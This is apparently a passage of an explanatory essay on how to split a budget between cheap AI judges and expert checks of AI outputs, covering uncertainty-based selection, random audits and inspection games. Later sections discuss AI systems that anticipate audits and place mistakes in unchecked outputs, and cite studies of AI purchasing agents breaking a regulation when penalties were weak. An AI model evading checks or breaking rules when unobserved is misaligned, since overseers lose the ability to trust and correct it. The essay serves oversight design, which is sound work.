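Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to split a training budget between expert labels costing $1 each and weak labels costing $0.10 each. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from a smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on correct answers, which stood in for expert labels. The table shows Llama-3 8B's accuracy on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, with the best split at each budget.

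| Budget | Weak share of labels, basic method | Basic method | Experts label the least certain items | Two examples added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | all | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | all | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | none | 87% | 87% | 88% |

Mixing weak and expert labels was best only at medium budgets. At $257, the best mixture had nine weak labels for each expert label, which split the money almost evenly between the two. Choosing which items the experts labelled helped at one budget, by 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Adding two examples to the prompt cost almost nothing and gained up to 5 points.

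Stronger models need fewer expert labels for tasks they can already do well. Ten labels were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92 per cent on MMLU questions, so the range of budgets where mixing expert labels with less expensive ones is worthwhile has probably fallen since 2024. The result doesn't extend to tasks that require expert knowledge the model hasn't learned.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that classifiers trained on a large set of AI labels beat those trained on human labels for three of four underlying models. The AI labels also cost less.

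For evaluation, labelling more items is often better than labelling the same items repeatedly. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label each for as many items as possible, even when labels are noisy. Suppose each label is right 80 per cent of the time and the budget covers 300 labels. A majority vote of three labels is right 89.6 per cent of the time, but the budget then covers only 100 items. Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between the classifiers to 0.6 of its true size with single labels, and to 0.79 with majority votes. The 100 items with majority votes are therefore only as informative as about 174 items with one label each, while the same budget could cover 300 such items.

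A buyer with several AI judges also has to decide whether to use the expert labels to pick out the most accurate few judges or to correct the probabilities of all of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that correcting the probabilities usually works better.

### Uncertainty scores that work only for some programs

Sending the most uncertain outputs to a trusted check makes sense only if an uncertainty score means the same thing for every output. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption with three small language models that wrote solutions to 500 programming problems. The trusted checks were unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known answers. Two of the models also answered 5,000 mathematics problems. The uncertainty score came from the probabilities each model assigned to the words and symbols it wrote.

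Yang compared three ways of spending a fixed budget:

- One threshold. Divide each score by the expected cost of the check, and check an output if its ratio is high compared with those seen so far.
- A learned rule. Adjust the score's weights after each check, and adjust the price placed on a check throughout.
- Separate thresholds. Sort the outputs into four classes by expected cost and set a threshold within each, so that every class gets about the same share of checks.

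The table shows the percentage of checked outputs that were wrong when the budget was 20 per cent of the cost of checking everything.

| Task and model | Random | One threshold | Learned rule | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 55 | 61 | 62 | 66 |
| Code, LLaMA3-8B | 64 | 69 | 69 | 84 |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 55 | 55 | 61 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 25 | 38 | 31 | 31 |
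| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 61 | 77 | 68 | 76 |

The learned rule gained less than 1 point over a single threshold on code and lost 7 to 9 points on mathematics. Yang attributes this to scores that are reliable in some classes and unreliable in others. GPT-4o-mini's score had a correlation of 0.06 with its errors among the programs that were most expensive to check. But LLaMA3's score became more reliable as checking became more expensive, so nobody can predict which class will have unreliable scores.

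For Qwen3, the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The correlation was 0.26 in the second most expensive class and 0.16 in the most expensive, but with about 125 programs in each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The percentages also overstate the benefit of separate thresholds. By Yang's figures for each class, a single threshold found about 64 wrong programs with 107 checks, while separate thresholds found about as many with 101. The improvement came from running fewer checks on the cheapest class, where errors were least common.

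Yang's remedy is to try both approaches on warm-up data. The system uses separate thresholds only if they do at least as well there and the classes differ enough in both error rate and reliability of the score. With the 20 per cent budget, this kept most of the gain on code and avoided almost all the loss on mathematics. But the test used trusted results for half the data, far more than most buyers could afford. Someone with a small budget would do better to start with random checks in every class and look for large differences.

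### When experts disagree

Two experts may give different verdicts on the same output. An AI judge can therefore be uncertain because it doesn't know what experts think, or because the experts themselves are split. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + the judge's ignorance of their views.

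More labels reduce only the second part. Lail's method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels, learned from earlier data, and then adds the real ones. Suppose the prediction counts as five labels, and the judge expects experts to split evenly on each of two answers. One answer already has ten expert labels, five on each side, and the other has none. The estimated share is one half for both, which is the most uncertain value, but its standard deviation is about 0.13 for the first answer and 0.20 for the second, so the next label should go to the second.

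Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each selection rule sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 83 per cent more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, so a buyer can start with that rule and do without the model.

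The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. In a separate test, the judge predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it revealed only that the dice were weighted, but its errors were almost the same in both cases.

If experts disagree because the instructions are vague, rewriting the instructions will help more than collecting more votes. If the disagreement is genuine, the right answer to record is the share of experts on each side, and scoring the AI against a single expert will make it look worse than it is. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system for labelling online retail data, treats human review as the truth but acknowledges that reviewers can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

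Experts also miss things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) drew on 45 scientists to compare human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two human reviewers' points overlapped by only 3.4 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82 per cent were correct. An AI reviewer is therefore a useful addition to a human panel, but AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do.

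The overlap between reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many faults remain. If two reviewers working independently each find 10 faults and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. They have found 16 between them, so about 9 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the same obvious faults.

### Keeping the cheap score out of the verdict

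An expert who sees an AI judge's grade may move their own grade towards it, whereas a full simulation isn't affected by a surrogate's score. In the earlier example, the fused estimate was 64, and the checked designs averaged 66 on the trusted scores and 72 on the surrogate's. If experts supplied the trusted scores and moved a third of the way towards the surrogate's, their average would be 68 and the estimate would rise to 66, leaving a third of the surrogate's bias uncorrected.

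The same influence makes the cheap check look better than it is. If the true correlation r is 0.7 and both sets of scores vary equally, experts who move their scores a third of the way toward the cheap check's scores will produce a measured r of 0.86. The buyer would then cut the number of expert reviews because of agreement that this influence had created.

The simplest protection is to have experts record a verdict before they see the grade. The queue should also mix randomly chosen outputs with the doubtful ones, since experts who know they are seeing only doubtful outputs will expect to find faults. Adding a few outputs with known faults shows how many the experts miss, and would reveal whether they read the outputs they approve without comment.

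Good writing can sway reviewers too. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that polished prose is no longer evidence of effort, because AI can produce it on demand, and proposes that reviewers of academic papers should mostly ignore it. This proposal is untested, and some unclear passages do reflect unclear thinking. A structured summary of the claims and evidence would let reviewers judge the substance before they read the prose.

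### Pricing an expert's time

An expert who earns $120 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each output costs $40 a check. If an AI judge costs $0.04 a check, the cost ratio c is 0.001, and by the earlier formula the judge improves an estimate of average quality whenever r is above about 0.06. The judge's price then hardly matters, and r limits the saving. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the saving is at most a factor of two.

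When an expert's hours are fixed, the wage is too low a price for a check. If the expert can review 120 outputs in a 40-hour week and the two-threshold rule sends 300, the right price is the one at which the rule sends only 120. That price equals the value of the best other check the expert could have made in the same time.

Delay has a cost as well. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that even high-quality review can fail because it covers too few outputs or arrives too late, for example while an AI agent waits for permission to act. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals,

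average time until a verdict = review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy).

A 20-minute review takes 40 minutes on average, including the wait, when the reviewer is busy half the time, and 200 minutes when they are busy 90 per cent of the time. Urgent reviews therefore need spare capacity, which would look like waste in a budget that counts only completed checks.

### Checking a whole output or a part

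To estimate the error rate across many long reports, an expert can check a few claims in each. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the best number per report:

√((time to read the report / time to check a claim) × (1 − s)/s),

where s is the correlation between errors in the same report. If reading takes 30 minutes and checking a claim takes 5, the expert should check about seven claims per report when s is 0.1. When s is 0.5, two or three are enough, because further claims from the same report add little new information. This rule is for averages. Accepting a particular report takes a much fuller check, as the earlier example with 100 claims showed.

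An expert can use binary search to find the first mistake in step-by-step reasoning if every intermediate result after that mistake is also wrong. When a 32-step derivation reaches a wrong result, checking the result of step 16 shows which half contains the first mistake. Repeating this on the remaining steps finds the mistake in five checks in total. The method fails if a later error can cancel an earlier one or if the steps don't depend on each other.

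Programs are well suited to staged checks, since some tests use much less of the budget than others. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly altering them, can run each new version through increasingly difficult tests and drop those that do badly early on. Suppose 1,000 programs take a test that uses 1 unit of the budget, the best 200 take one that uses 10, and the best 50 of those take one that uses 100. This uses 8,000 units in total, while giving every program the last test would use 100,000. But if each of the first two stages wrongly drops 10 per cent of the good programs that reach it, only 81 per cent of the good programs reach the last test. Letting a few rejected programs through at random would show whether the early tests are too strict.

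### Outputs without a measurable distance

The corrected average, random audits and the two-threshold rule treat each output separately, so they carry over from engineering to AI outputs as long as the experts' verdicts are sound. The rules for choosing what to check next carry over less well because they need a number to optimize, which an engineer trying to reduce drag already has. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing hypotheses to test by plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. But Codreanu told Gamble that the hard part is deciding what to optimize, since one hypothesis may be easy to test but minor, while another may be expensive and uncertain but far more valuable.

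The largest gap is the lack of a reliable measure of distance between outputs, which was also an obstacle to using a trust radius. If an expert's verdict on one answer gives no information about any other, 50 reviews settle only 50 answers, and the rest depend on the low-fidelity check.

The usual substitute is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, selected responses for labelling that were both good and different from one another. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained in the standard way with the same labelling budget. This shows that diversity can help to avoid redundant labels, but a verdict on one response may still not hold for similar ones. For example, reversing one sign in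 a correct proof can make it wrong while leaving the text almost unchanged. Lail included distance between embeddings among the signals for how far to trust the judge, but it made almost no difference on the sentence pairs, perhaps because the pairs were all short and similar in kind.

A buyer can test a proposed distance measure on outputs that experts have already reviewed. If 20 per cent of outputs are faulty, two outputs chosen at random will get the same verdict 68 per cent of the time. If outputs and their nearest neighbours get the same verdict only about that often, the distance carries no information about correctness. If their verdicts match 90 per cent of the time, a surrogate that learns from nearby verdicts is worth trying.

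## Checking a system that can anticipate the checks

The engineering methods assume that a cheap check's errors don't depend on whether anyone will run the expensive one, which is true of a coarse simulation of a wing. The assumption may fail for an AI system that learns from the results of checks. Suppose its developers penalize every mistake that reviewers find, and reviewers read only the outputs that the cheap check scores as doubtful. Training then discourages only mistakes in those outputs, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be in outputs that nobody reads. This requires no intent, just as a search can exploit a surrogate's errors without any. A system that could predict which outputs reviewers would read might also produce this pattern on purpose.

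### Which guarantees survive

Rules that choose checks by uncertainty work only while a given score from the cheap check keeps predicting the same pass rate on the trusted check. Suppose 98 of every 100 outputs scoring 0.98 used to pass the trusted check. If the system now produces 20 extra bad outputs with that score for every original 100, only 98 in 120 will pass, or about 82 per cent. With the costs used earlier, the two-threshold rule accepts every output scoring above 0.95 without a trusted check, so it won't detect the drop.

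Choosing checks by disagreement fails in a similar way, because the rule never selects a mistake that every model in the committee accepts. A bigger budget hardly helps either rule, because the extra checks go to the same kinds of output.

The corrected estimator for a batch average remains valid even if the system can anticipate the checks, because its proof uses only each output's chance of getting a trusted check, which the auditor sets. The estimate is unbiased no matter which outputs contain mistakes, provided that every chance is above zero, the outputs are final before the auditor draws the sample, and the trusted check is right.

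Mistakes in rarely checked places still make the estimate less precise. The error formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues divides the cheap check's squared error on each output by that output's chance of a trusted check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the cheap check scores all 100 as certainly good but is right about the rest. If outputs that look certain have a 2 per cent chance of a trusted check, the estimated number of bad outputs is 100 on average, with a standard error of 70. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the standard error is over 220. Every output should therefore have a minimum chance of a trusted check, even if its score looks certain. Kiyani and colleagues send a small random share of both accepted and rejected outputs to the trusted check, which provides this minimum.

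Random audits also still work, as long as nobody can predict them. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare-dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, so that AI agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

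### The arithmetic of random audits

If 1 per cent of outputs were bad, 300 random audits would all come back clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So 300 clean audits give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The number of clean audits needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. The size of the batch hardly matters, and 300 audits give almost the same bound for a million outputs as for 10,000. If one of the 300 audits finds a failure, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

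Auditing a fixed percentage of outputs can miss every bad one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and each output has a 2 per cent chance of being audited. The audits will find two bad outputs on average, but the chance of finding none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Raising the audit rate to 3 per cent lowers that chance to about 5 per cent.

These figures assume that an audit always recognizes a bad output. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and notices 80 per cent of the faults in those inspected. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, in one audit and 69 per cent over three. With the same 80 per cent detection rate, 300 clean audits of AI outputs would rule out failure rates above 1.25 per cent, rather than above 1 per cent. Repeated audits can catch a recurring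 kind of mistake, but a particular bad output usually has only one chance of being audited before someone uses it.

The bound also applies only to the outputs the auditor sampled from. After the developers update the system or give it a new kind of task, the earlier clean audits provide little evidence about its failure rate.

### Failures too rare or too grave for audits

Showing that fewer than one output in a million fails would take about 3 million audits that find no failures, which would cost $120 million at $40 each. Importance sampling can reduce the number of audits only if a low-fidelity model can predict roughly where the failures are, which is in doubt here.

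When a failure would be grave, it is often better to check every output. Suppose one failure does as much harm as 10,000 trusted checks cost. Checking an output is then worthwhile whenever its chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000. A random audit would need about 30,000 clean results to show that the failure rate is below this level. If there are only 10,000 outputs, checking all of them takes fewer checks than the audit would.

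When there are too many outputs for that, the buyer can sort them by the harm they could do instead of by their scores. For example, a hospital could have a pharmacist check every AI-written change to a drug dose before anyone acts on it, and audit only a sample of appointment letters. A 2 per cent audit of dose changes would miss 98 per cent of the harmful ones, and may catch the rest too late.

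### Inspection games

Since the 1960s, when arms-control agreements raised the problem, game theorists have studied inspections that the inspected party can anticipate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work and its applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. It treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

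In the simplest model, a party that breaks a rule gains g if nobody checks and loses L if somebody does. Obeying the rule gives zero. If the chance of a check is p, the expected payoff from a violation is

(1 − p) × g − p × L,

which is negative when p is above g/(g + L). If L is nine times g, checking just over one case in ten makes violations unprofitable. If L equals g, the inspector has to check more than half. Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control, stated as a limit on the chance that a violation goes undetected. If checks catch only 80 per cent of violations, the required rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

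The formula suggests that a harsher penalty can replace some of the checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds in a related model that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product. But combinations with the same product are not equally good for the people concerned.

Inspectors have incentives too. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5 per cent. If a check costs €1.50, the model predicts that 2.5 per cent of passengers will dodge, because at that level the fines just pay for the checks. If everyone paid the fare, checks would bring in no fines, so an inspector who wanted to cover costs would stop checking, and passengers would start dodging again.

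An inspector can escape this cycle by committing to a random schedule and keeping to it even when nobody seems to be cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits, the other party obeys the rules while any inspections remain, then breaks them in every later period in which it stands to gain. Without commitment, the other party sometimes breaks the rules even before the inspections run out.

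Suppose an auditor can make one inspection in three periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from an unpunished one. The best schedule gives each of the first two periods a 25 per cent chance of inspection and the last a 50 per cent chance, because an early inspection leaves later periods unprotected. Checking every AI output with the same fixed probability avoids this problem, since no one can use past checks to predict when the next one will come. The auditor must also keep enough of the budget to last until the end.

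### Does deterrence apply to an AI system?

A person who is caught might be fined or lose a job, and the closest equivalent for an AI system is a penalty in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection model to this case. It uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so the AI system doesn't have to reason about penalties. The gain g is the extra reward that training gives a persuasive wrong answer when nobody checks it, and the loss L is the net reward lost when a check exposes it. Training makes wrong answers less likely on average when the checking rate is above g/(g + L).

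In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor is also an AI system that learns from its own rewards. At equilibrium, a harsher penalty for wrong answers makes audits less frequent but doesn't change the share of wrong answers, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. The researchers therefore keep adjusting both systems' rewards during training.

They tested this on a coding model with 7 billion parameters, which could write a program or decline to, while a second model tried to write a test that the program would fail. With adjusted rewards, wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all responses, counting those in which the model declined. With fixed rewards, the share ended at about 60 per cent. On a separate set of problems, the share was 57 per cent with adjusted rewards and 84 per cent with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but the model trained with adjusted rewards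 declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment shows that well-chosen rewards can reduce wrong answers, but it doesn't show that occasional audits are enough, because every program also went through reference tests during training.

The argument for deterrence is weaker once a system is in use. If nobody retrains the model on the results, being caught has no consequences for it, and it can respond only to what it reads about checks. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how models respond by having twelve language models act as purchasing assistants. The prompt described a regulation that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones.

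Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in every trial when the prompt mentioned no fine, in only 34 per cent when it described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and in every trial when it described strong enforcement. This fits a calculation of expected fines, except that the model obeyed less often with a weak penalty than with none. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time with or without the small fine, while no level of enforcement made GLM 4.7 Flash reliably obedient. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials. Because the company would pay the fine, the results show how models weigh a cost to their employer.

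Another experiment found no deterrent effect on language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a game in which letting players punish one another raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

Many AI mistakes are also unintentional. A penalty can't make a model solve a problem it isn't capable of solving, but it can teach the model to decline, as happened in the coding experiment.

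Deterrence is therefore most plausible during training, where developers control both the penalty and the checking rate. Even there, nobody knows g for a given kind of mistake, so checking one output in ten isn't a safe default. It makes more sense to base the number of audits on the failure rate they need to rule out, which doesn't depend on the system's motives, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

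### Splitting the budget

Suppose there are 10,000 outputs and the budget covers trusted checks on 500 of them. The low-fidelity check flags 1,000 outputs as doubtful, of which 80 are bad. Another 20 bad outputs are among the 9,000 it doesn't flag. The table compares three ways to spend the budget, with outputs chosen at random within each group.

| Trusted checks | Bad outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
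|---|---|---|
| 500 from the whole batch | 5 | 43 |
| 500 flagged | 40 | no estimate for unflagged outputs |
| 200 flagged, 300 unflagged | 17 | 30 |

Checking only flagged outputs finds the most bad ones, but it can hide a change in where the bad outputs are. Suppose the system changes so that only 10 flagged outputs are bad, along with 300 unflagged ones. The 500 targeted checks now find about 5 bad outputs instead of 40, which looks like a great improvement even though the total number of bad outputs has tripled. With the mixed split, the 300 audits of unflagged outputs find about 10 bad ones, and the chance of finding none is below 1 in 10,000.

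With the earlier correction for uneven sampling, the mixed split also estimates the total better than spreading all 500 checks evenly. Each flagged output has a 20 per cent chance of a check, and each unflagged one 3.3 per cent. The correction works only because the auditor draws the flagged outputs at random too, since always taking the 200 most doubtful would leave the other 800 flagged outputs with no chance of a check.

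If the system can predict its own scores, deterrence for unflagged outputs depends on their 3.3 per cent chance of being checked, not the 5 per cent average. The loss L would then have to be at least 29 times g, compared with 19 times if checks were spread evenly.

Research on fraud suggests checking claims more often when a false one would gain more. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), an agency announces an audit rate for each type of claim, and applicants then decide what to report. Suppose three types of claim pay $100, $200 and $400, and the penalty for a false one is $500. Audit rates of 10, 30 and 70 per cent make every type of false claim worth $50 on average, so all are equally tempting. Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adjusting the rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports brings no advantage, whereas in engineering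 most of the benefit of active learning comes from adjusting to results. However, the paper's model has no cheap check of individual claims, so it doesn't show that flags are useless.

A reasonable way to divide a budget is the following:

1. Check every output whose failure would do too much harm to risk.
2. Choose the failure rate to rule out among unflagged outputs, and set aside 3 divided by that rate for random audits of them.
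3. Spend the rest on flagged outputs, with higher checking rates where a failure would do more harm or a bad output would earn more reward in training.
4. If the audits find more failures than expected, retrain the cheap check on the results and draw a fresh sample.

A small budget can't cover all of this. Setting aside half of 50 trusted checks for audits rules out only failure rates above about 11 per cent. Those 25 audits are enough to notice that the low-fidelity check has stopped working, but far too few to show that the unflagged outputs are safe.
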